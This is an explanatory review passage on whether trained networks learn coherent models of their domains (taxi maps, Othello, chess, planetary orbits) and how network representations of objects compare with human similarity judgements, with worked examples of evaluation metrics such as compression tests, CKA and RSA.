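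An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across inputs. The error of 0.012 in the example could come from a model that is off by about 0.11 on every input, or from one that is perfect on 99% of inputs and off by 1.1 on the rest. The difference matters to anyone worried about rare failures.

Simon and colleagues accept this limit and see learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability as complementary. A theory of training could show when common assumptions hold, for example that a network gives each feature its own direction, or that a few components carry out each behaviour. It could also explain why training produces a particular mechanism. So far, interpretability findings have often prompted theoretical work instead, as when theorists set out to explain the waves that others had found in modular-addition networks.

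## Taxi routes, board games and orbits: whether a model has learned its domain

A model can have a low error on its training task without having learned the rules behind the data. Task-model alignment predicts how well a kernel will learn one target function, but a domain such as a city or a board game involves many tasks. A driver who knows Manhattan can plan a route, get around a closed street and say which of two hotels is closer. A model that has learned only the patterns in typical routes might only be able to plan a route. To tell the difference, researchers train models on data from domains whose states and rules they know exactly.

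### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides, using ride records and a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, but the transformers never received the map.

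One model, with 89.3 million parameters, learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. Two others had 1.5 billion parameters each. One learned from 31 million shortest routes, with the distances varied to mimic traffic, and the other from 91 million random walks. On new pairs of origins and destinations, 96% to 99% of the generated routes were valid, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

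The researchers also trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a fact about the input from a network's activations. The probe identified the current intersection correctly at least 91% of the time. So by the usual standards, all three models seemed to have learned the map.

### Why legal turns are weak evidence

The street map is a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. In the taxi data, the state is the current intersection plus the destination, and the symbols are the turns.

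Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the automaton if it allows exactly the legal turns in every state. But a model that predicts next turns almost perfectly may still be far from recovering it. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, although it keeps no record of the board.

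The Myhill-Nerode theorem suggests a better test. For any two states in an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence of symbols is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so checking only the next symbol isn't enough.

### Compression and distinction on a small grid

Suppose a town has eight intersections, and traffic can go only east or south:

| Northern street | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
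|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern street | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

From intersection 1, the routes "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to intersection 6. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after both routes. For example, a car can go east twice from intersection 6, so a model that allows this after only one of the routes fails, because it treats the same intersection as two different ones.

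The distinction test compares routes that lead to different places. From 1, "east" leads to 2 and "east, east" leads to 3. Both places allow a turn east or south, so the next turn can't tell them apart. These continuations can, because they are legal from 2 but run off the map from 3:

- east, east
- east, south, east
- south, east, east

Suppose a model allows all three after the route to 2, but after the route to 3 it rules out only "east, east". This matches one of the three real differences, so the model's recall is 1/3. Suppose it also allows "south, south" after the route to 2 but not after the route to 3. This difference is spurious, because no car in this town can go south twice in a row. Only one of the model's two differences is real, so its precision is 1/2.

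The taxi models did much worse on these tests than on the probe:

| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varied distances | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For each pair of routes, the compression test sampled 30 continuations after one route and failed the pair if any turn in them did not also have a probability above 1% after the other. This is a strict test. If each continuation had an independent 2% chance of containing such a turn, only about 55% of pairs would pass, so a score of 0.50 is compatible with rare errors. Rare errors can still matter, however. When the researchers looked only one turn ahead, the random-walk model scored 100%.

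### The implied map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and fitted streets to them to see what map the routes implied. They kept the intersections in their true positions and added a false street only when no real one fitted. Even for the random-walk model, the resulting map had streets labelled "north-west" that headed east, and others that would need flyovers. Random errors alone would not explain this, because when the researchers put them into correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map stayed much closer to the real one.

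They then forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance at each turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
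| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, a route of 40 turns has at least one detour about a third of the time. If the routes were about that long, a detour must usually have caused the model trained on shortest paths to fail. Its training data contained no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, whereas random walks go everywhere.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

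The best-known evidence for world models comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. More than 99% of its predicted moves were legal. Linear probes, which classified each square as black, white or empty using only weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on over 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer cut the error to between 1.7% and 4.6% in the network's deeper layers. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed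 accordingly, so the network was using the information that these probes had detected.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler encoding, in which the network represents each square relative to the player about to move, as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Since the same rule applies to both players, the network does not have to learn it separately for black and white. Linear probes trained on these labels were over 99% accurate from the end of layer 4 onwards.

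The relative encoding also explains why the earlier linear probes failed. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so a black disc is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones. To recover a disc's colour, a probe must combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is using an exclusive or, which a single weighted sum can't compute.

### Many local rules

Later researchers asked how the network works out the board and the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. On its own, this rule would be wrong if D4 were empty, so other neurons would have to correct it.

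Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. To test the rules, the researchers switched off the neurons for a particular line of discs. For squares outside the central 4-by-4 block, this cut a move's probability to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.8% where a different line did. The effect is selective but usually incomplete, so other mechanisms must also contribute.

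These local rules are compatible with the probe results, since a network can store a board and update it with many small rules. But they are evidence against the network having learned a compact model of the game. A programmer would write one rule and apply it in eight directions from any square, while Othello-GPT seems to have separate rules for many particular lines on the board.

Many local rules can still add up to consistent behaviour. Vafa and colleagues tested two of Li's networks. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27, although both did well on probes and legal moves. When each turn had a 10% chance of a forced random move, 97% of the random-game network's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the championship network's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes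 that a model recovers the structure of a world only as far as its data require.

### Chess against an adversary

Chess is another convenient test because a list of moves determines the board exactly (*Chess-World-Model*, 2026). In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models with the GPT-2 architecture and 86 million parameters each. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The researchers then tested each model against a program that played white and chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

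Every model eventually made illegal moves. The one trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in fewer than 40% of games that began with openings from its training data, but in 86% of those that began with 60 random legal moves. Training on random games did not fix this, since a model trained on 10 million of them made an illegal move in 97% of games, even after familiar openings.

The board that a probe could decode also seemed to have little influence on the models' moves. In one experiment, most illegal moves by models trained on large datasets were also illegal on the decoded board, so the models predicted these moves even though the information needed to rule them out was available. However, the probe read only the last layer, where the network has nearly finished choosing its move. The network could have used the board in earlier layers, as Othello-GPT seems to.

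### The inductive-bias probe

Tests of continuations examine a model on the task it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead test how a model learns something new. Their inductive-bias probe isn't a probe of activations. For a domain with a finite number of states, it works like this:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on a small set of sequences, each with the label of the state it leads to.
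3. Use the fine-tuned model to label other sequences.
4. Repeat with many sets of random labels, starting from the original model each time.

In the small town, suppose intersection 6 has the label 1, and the fine-tuning data include the route "east, south". A model that has learned the map should also give 1 to "south, east". Two scores measure this, where m(x) is the fine-tuned model's label for sequence x:

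respecting state = probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same state
distinguishing state = 1 − probability that m(x) = m(x′) when they lead to different states

The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Both measures are needed, because a model that gives every input the same label would respect state perfectly without distinguishing between states. For continuous states, the researchers measure how well the output for one input predicts the output for another, and compare this with an oracle that receives the true state.

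A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. The same architecture with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure, training on Othello had not helped. The trained models tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. Models fine-tuned to output the whole board often got it wrong but still got the set of legal moves right.

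Yet the trained transformer scored 96% on a more natural task, identifying which colour had more discs, against 75% for the untrained one. A likely reason is that the trained network already encodes the squares, and the disc count is a simple function of them, while random labels on whole boards are not.

### Good orbits and wrong forces

For planetary motion, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planets' positions in 10 million sequences, each from a simulated solar system. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions on new data. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained them and applied to other problems:

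F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here, F is the force between the sun and a planet, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

On the inductive-bias probe, the transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in similar ones. The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict forces, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including:

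- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five leave out distance entirely. The oracle, a simple method that received the true state, led to Newton's law every time.

The network need not contain any of these formulas. Symbolic regression will find some formula for almost any numbers, and bad predictions can lead it to strange formulas. A planet's mass also can't be worked out from the positions, because it has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit. To deal with this, the researchers included two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again failed to recover the law.

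### Kepler's model or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure, using the published orbit model and new transformers. The orbit model divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treats each bin as a separate token, so neighbouring positions start training with unrelated embeddings. Even after training, a linear probe of the embeddings explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. A network can't calculate the force accurately from such a poor representation of distance.

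Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Positions available | Variation explained in the force | Variation explained in the ellipse's shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
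| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

Newton's laws suggest why two positions favour the force. For a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

A model given two positions has the first two terms and lacks only the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The models with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately than the more Newtonian model, which had a shorter context.

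This makes the original transformer harder to judge, because a model that hasn't learned Newton's forces may still have learned a coherent description of orbits. But the evidence comes from linear probes, which don't show whether a network uses the information they find. The researchers also chose the two-position limit because they knew the form of Newton's laws.

### Three definitions of a match

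These studies define learning a domain differently. A model may count as having learned its domain if a probe can decode the state from its activations, if it treats histories that lead to the same state the same way, or if it transfers to new tasks that depend on the state.

| Model | Decodable state | Consistent state | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi model, shortest routes | Yes (91%) | No (compression 0.10) | No test |
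| Othello-GPT, random games | Yes (over 99%) | Nearly (compression 0.98) | Mixed results for a similar transformer |
| Orbit transformer | Partly (86% of the variation in coordinates) | No test | Poor |

Decodability is the weakest definition. The moves so far determine the state, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the state from a network that merely retained the moves. In the small town, a probe could find the intersection by counting the turns east and south, even if the model used only the last turn to choose the next. Simple probes and interventions reduce this problem. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) could read the board even from an Othello-GPT with a single layer.

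Consistency is a better standard for anyone who relies on the model's outputs, and checking it requires no access to the weights. But it doesn't test how the model represents the state, so a large collection of local rules can meet it. Transfer comes closest to what people mean by understanding a domain, but the result also depends on the fine-tuning method and the choice of new tasks. For example, the Othello transformer looks poor when tested on random labels but good when tested on counting discs. Anyone who claims that a model has learned its domain should therefore name the tasks the claim covers.

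### What small models say about frontier systems

All the trained models discussed so far learned from one kind of sequence. A frontier language model was also trained on text about Newton's laws and the rules of chess, and it can reason in writing before it answers. Results from a taxi model therefore do not show that a frontier model lacks a coherent map of Manhattan. But a frontier model's correct answers can also come from an inconsistent account of the domain, so correct answers alone are not enough to show that its account is coherent.

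The few direct tests of language models give mixed results. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed the answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions with 10 of the 450 force values and asked them to fill in the rest. They report mostly poor predictions, though the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

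*From Word to World* (2025) tested whether language models could predict the next state of text-based environments. Given three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 73% accuracy in SciWorld, while open models trained on SciWorld's state changes reached 98%.

More recent systems do well at planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly written tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best conventional planner 234, while GPT-5 performed about as well as the conventional planners. Scores dropped when meaningless names replaced the meaningful ones, although Gemini remained competitive. The prompts include the rules, so these tasks test whether a model can use a world model it is given, whereas the taxi and Othello models had to infer theirs from examples.

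An AI agent can also keep its map outside the network, for example in a program that simulates the environment, where people can inspect it directly, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes a test for explicit world models written by language models, including models of games. The test checks that each model runs and that its states, actions and transitions are consistent with one another. It then compares the model with a reference, measuring how much of the reference the model reproduces and how much of the model matches the reference. Some mismatches may be harmless, since two correct models can divide a game into states differently. The comparison covers only the first three steps from the starting state, so it would miss any later errors.

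## Object similarity as judged by people and by networks

A network can represent its domain accurately and still organise it differently from a person. It can differ from human cognition by giving different answers, by having a different geometry of representations, so that two things people find unrelated are close together, or by reaching its answers through a different mechanism. Agreement in one of these respects doesn't guarantee agreement in the others. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gets 36 + 59 right without using the method that children learn at school.

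Much of the evidence concerns pictures of everyday objects, because psychologists have collected millions of human judgements about them.

### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at pictures of three objects and picks the one that fits least. Two objects count as similar if people tend to keep them together whatever the third object is. The THINGS picture database covers 1,854 objects, and researchers have published 4.7 million human choices about them.

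In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to VGG-16, an image classifier that neuroscientists often compare with the brain. A classifier has no output for "odd one out", so the researchers used the activations in the layer just before the output. For each pair in a set of three pictures, they multiplied the activations neuron by neuron and added up the products. They treated the pair with the highest total as the most similar and the remaining picture as the odd one out. They did this for 20 million sets of three, drawn from 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects.

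They then used one statistical method to find the dimensions behind both sets of choices. It gives every object i a score yᵢ on each dimension, which can't be negative, and predicts choices like this:

sᵢⱼ = yᵢ₁yⱼ₁ + yᵢ₂yⱼ₂ + yᵢ₃yⱼ₃ + …

probability that i and j stay together = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ))

The method starts with random scores on 150 dimensions and adjusts them to make the observed choices more probable. It also pushes most scores towards zero and drops dimensions on which hardly any object scores much above zero. The method doesn't name the dimensions, so people have to look at the highest-scoring pictures on each one and work out what they have in common.

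An invented example with two dimensions, food and roundness, shows how the scores lead to choices:

| Object | Person's scores (food, round) | Network's scores (food, round) |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Banana | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Tennis ball | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

For the person, s is 4 for the lemon and banana, 1 for the lemon and ball, and 0 for the banana and ball, so the ball is the odd one out with a probability of 94%. For the network, s is 4 for the lemon and ball, so the banana is the odd one out with the same probability. The person and the network have the same two dimensions but weight them differently.

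### Visual and semantic dimensions

The real choices produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. These dimensions reproduced 83% of the variation in picture similarity for people and 84% for the network. Disagreement between people limits how much any model could explain, and the human dimensions captured 91% of that explainable variation.

In a 2024 preprint by Mahner and colleagues, two experts rated each dimension without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They called it visual if it reflected a property such as "round" or "green", and semantic if it reflected knowledge about the object, such as a link to food or technology. Semantic dimensions were clearly the most common in people, whereas most of the network's were visual or a mixture of the two. The experts rated 5 human dimensions and 6 of the network's as unclear. In a separate rating, the dimensions they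 couldn't interpret accounted for 3.8% of the variance in the human scores and 8.0% in the network's.

The experts agreed on 82% of the visual-or-semantic ratings, but they worked in the laboratory that ran the study. As a check, Mahner and colleagues tried to predict the dimensions from representations of the objects' names that a model had learned from text alone. As expected, these representations predicted semantic dimensions better than visual ones. For the human dimensions, this test separated the two types with up to 90% accuracy. The visual bias also appeared in four other networks, though it was smaller in one of them, CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions.

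Even dimensions that seem to match can differ in what they cover. The best-matched pairs of human and network dimensions had a correlation of about 0.8. One human dimension gave high scores to animals, while its nearest counterpart in VGG-16 gave some animals very low scores and gave high scores to cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time from the fitted scores to see which mattered most for each choice. In many cases, people and the network made the same choice because of different dimensions.

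But judging similarity differs from recognising an object. People may also rely on visual properties when they recognise something at a glance, which Mahner and colleagues regard as an open question. The comparison also depends on how the researchers calculate similarity from the network's activity. Nobody trained VGG-16 to judge similarity, and adding up products over all the neurons lets the most active ones dominate the total. The network might contain the semantic information but give it too little weight.

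### Retraining networks on human judgements

More accurate classifiers don't necessarily judge object similarity more as people do. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports a correlation of only 0.099 between a network's ImageNet accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, and its agreement with people on the THINGS dataset. The training objective affected agreement, but the architecture didn't seem to.

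Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, argue that networks do not capture the broad categories people use to group objects. A network may capture which breeds of dog look alike but not that dogs and fish, which look very different, are both animals. One classifier represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because their images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

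The researchers used human judgements to correct this in three stages:

1. They took a large vision model called SigLIP and fitted a linear transformation, x′ = Wx + b, that made its representations x reproduce people's choices on THINGS, including how uncertain people were.
2. They used this "teacher" to sort *ImageNet* photographs into clusters, drew two photographs from one cluster and a third from another, and recorded the probabilities that the teacher gave to the three possible pairs.
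3. They fine-tuned other vision models, the "students", to give the same probabilities.

If p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the loss is:

average over triplets of [p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/q₃)] + λ × (squared change in the student's weights)

The last term keeps the student close to its original weights, so that it doesn't lose the fine distinctions it has already learned.

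The teacher's odd-one-out choices matched people's 61.7% of the time, and the highest possible score was 66.7% because people disagree with each other. The teacher used only a linear transformation of SigLIP's existing activations, so SigLIP must already have contained much of the information behind human choices. At least for this model, the difference from people was largely in the geometry of the activations.

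To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people at three levels of abstraction. Guessing would give 33%.

| Level | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary between two categories | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

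The students exceed the human figure in two rows because the researchers count the majority's choice as the correct answer. A model that predicts the majority's choice can easily outscore an individual who sometimes disagrees with it.

Retraining also helped with other tasks. When the students had only one labelled example of each class, they improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On a set of photographs that usually mislead networks, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The students' uncertainty about a triplet was also more closely related to how long people took to answer it. For broadly different categories, the correlation between the two rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

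These gains suggest that the new geometry does more than reproduce answers to one psychological test. But the method ignores the context in which people judge similarity, and people from different cultures may judge differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues add in their 2024 preprint that human judgement has flaws that a technical system might be better without. Even with a more human geometry, the students may not process pictures as people do.

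### Three scores for four objects

Networks have different numbers of neurons, and no neuron in one corresponds to a particular neuron in another. Researchers therefore compare the relations between inputs. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008. It lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each system, then correlates the lists:

RSA = correlation between d_A(i, j) and d_B(i, j) over all pairs of inputs

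The method needs only a list of distances or similarities, so it can also compare a network with human choices or a brain scan. The overall score for VGG-16 and people on THINGS was 0.55.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) in 2019. Its linear version subtracts each neuron's average activation, then calculates a kernel K(i, j) by multiplying the activations for inputs i and j neuron by neuron and adding the products. The score is:

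CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²)

The sums run over all i and j, including i = j. A score of 1 means the kernels are the same apart from their overall size. Other measures ignore distances and count how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both systems.

Suppose two networks represent four objects with a single neuron each:

| Object | Activation in A | Nearest neighbour in A | Activation in B | Nearest neighbour in B |
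|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | Dog | 0 | Rabbit |
| Dog | 1 | Cat | 3 | Rabbit |
| Rabbit | 3 | Dog | 1 | Cat |
| Truck | 20 | Rabbit | 20 | Dog |

The average activation is 6 in both. After subtracting it, A has −6, −5, −3 and 14, and B has −6, −3, −5 and 14. With one neuron, the formula for CKA reduces to:

CKA = (36 + 15 + 15 + 196)² / (266 × 266) = 0.97

The networks are almost identical by CKA, but no object has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the neighbour score is 0. CKA is high because both networks put the truck far from the animals, and the large products for the truck outweigh the differences in how the networks place the animals.

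RSA gives 0.98 with an ordinary correlation of the distances, but 0.71 with a correlation of their ranks. Mahner and colleagues used the ordinary correlation, while Muttenthaler and colleagues used ranks, so their scores aren't directly comparable. All of these numbers are correct, but CKA is more useful for checking whether the networks separate vehicles from animals, and the neighbour score is more useful for checking which animals they would confuse.

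### Whether capable models converge

The choice of measure matters a great deal for the claim by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". A photograph and its caption are both partial records of the same scene, so a vision model and a language model that each learn enough about the world should relate things in similar ways. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows of real objects on a cave wall.

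Huh and colleagues mainly measured how similar two models were by checking whether they gave the same items the same nearest neighbours. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had representations more similar to one another. To compare vision with language, they gave photographs from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether each photograph's nearest neighbours matched its caption's. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

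They suggest three reasons for this convergence. Few representations can serve many tasks, so training on more tasks should leave less room for models to differ. Larger models can also represent more functions, so they are more likely to find the best solution if one exists. Finally, networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the range of likely results. But the researchers accept that the convergence has limits, because different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

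Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with a model's size even when the networks' activations are unrelated. If two networks with d neurons each give unrelated random activations to n inputs, the CKA between them is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 neurons, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.89 for 8,000. Real activations are less evenly spread than random ones, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. The expected share of matching neighbours doesn't depend on the number of neurons. It is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared, or about 1% for k = 10 and 1,000 inputs.

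Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models provide more pairs of layers to compare, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the photographs and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They took the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded and rescaled the real score s:

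calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

If s is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calculated how closely each measure followed the language model's ability:

| Measure | Correlation with ability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well one set of points can be rotated onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
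| Shared nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis. Their conclusion doesn't undermine the main result of Huh and colleagues, which used neighbours, but it removes much of the support for a shared global geometry. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and Gröger and colleagues report a lack of calibrated evidence for global convergence, not proof that it is absent.

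They also argue that global convergence would imply local convergence. This holds if the two geometries match exactly, but the four-object example shows that a high CKA score doesn't guarantee local convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) therefore tests separately whether models agree on relations between inputs and on distances, at both local and global scales.

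Other critics accept that the representations are similar but reject the inference that they are converging on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a statistical model of reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls for an analysis based on what models do with their representations, because alignment alone may reflect spurious correlations. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so models might instead be converging on the part of the world that people choose to record.

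Agreement between models doesn't guarantee agreement with people either. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models with different training objectives differed in overall structure until the retraining made them more humanlike, and so more like one another. But *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions in varied networks and found some that recur across architectures and tasks. These shared dimensions matched brain scans of people looking at pictures better than dimensions specific to one network did.

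### Patterns that people don't see

Networks can also classify pictures using patterns that people don't notice. The best-known demonstration is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong answer. The experiment used such changes to build a training set:

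1. Train an ordinary classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs.
2. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and pick another class at random, say "cat".
3. Change the pixels slightly until the classifier answers "cat", though a person still sees a dog.
4. Label the altered photograph "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
5. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

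To a person, the labels in this training set look as random as the ones Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used. Training on their random labels did not help networks classify new photographs, but the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The slight changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in photographs of real cats.

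A stricter version changed each label to the next class in a fixed order, so every dog got the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible content would then mislabel ordinary photographs, but the trained network still classified 43.7% of them correctly.

The paper calls such patterns non-robust features. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst small change to each x. Non-robust features are useful but fail this second test. In this view, adversarial examples arise because a network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

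The experiment has held up better than the general claim in the paper's title. In a 2019 discussion in the journal *Distill*, Gabriel Goh found that traces of robust features could explain part of the result with random classes, but not the one with the fixed order. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are bugs. Li and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that non-robust features are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. They think these features are more like shortcuts that suit one type of training.

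People are also somewhat sensitive to such changes. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed participants pairs of altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance.

### Whether a high score shows a shared mechanism

A network may score high on similarity to people while relying on patterns that people miss. This concern is central to the case Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues make in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). Researchers had often called networks the best models of human vision because they predicted brain activity and behaviour better than other models. Bowers and colleagues object that the tests of these predictions mostly use collections of natural pictures, in which many properties vary together.

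Suppose one system recognises objects by shape and another by surface texture. Cats and dogs have similar shapes and fur, while cars and trucks have similar shapes and paint. Both systems will group the animals together and the vehicles together, so representational similarity analysis (RSA) could give a perfect score. A picture that combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin would distinguish the two systems. Geirhos and colleagues ran that experiment in 2019. People usually answered "cat", while standard networks tended to answer "elephant".

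Bowers and colleagues want more tests of this kind, which change one property while holding the others fixed. They say networks account for few of the findings psychologists have made this way.

Several researchers who model the brain replied in the same journal. Golan, Taylor, Kriegeskorte and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, so a failure counts against the particular network tested, and researchers can try another architecture, objective or set of training data. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues stressed that a theory of vision should make predictions for any picture, as networks do, unlike most verbal theories. They proposed turning each failure into a benchmark that future models have to pass.

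These are good reasons to keep using networks in the study of vision, but they don't answer the objection to the scores. A model may make the best available predictions and still rely on different properties than people do, as the cages in VGG-16's "animal" dimension suggest. Both sides could accept adding controlled experiments to the benchmarks, which would answer the objection.

*MAME* (2026) uses participants' responses to search for changes to a picture that people can't perceive. It found that people and networks agreed well on high-level features but differed in low-level processing, which is surprising because the visual cortex inspired the early layers of convolutional networks. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) found that several types of network could match people's behaviour well, but at different depths. The best match was always in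 the final layer of convolutional networks, but in the middle of transformers trained on pictures and text. Two networks can therefore have similar scores even though their processing is organised differently.

### Language models and human concepts

A language model can do the odd-one-out task from the objects' names alone. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices about the THINGS objects from each of two models, one of which also received the pictures. Each model's choices yielded 66 dimensions. Most were easy to interpret, and the dimensions grouped objects into categories much as people do.

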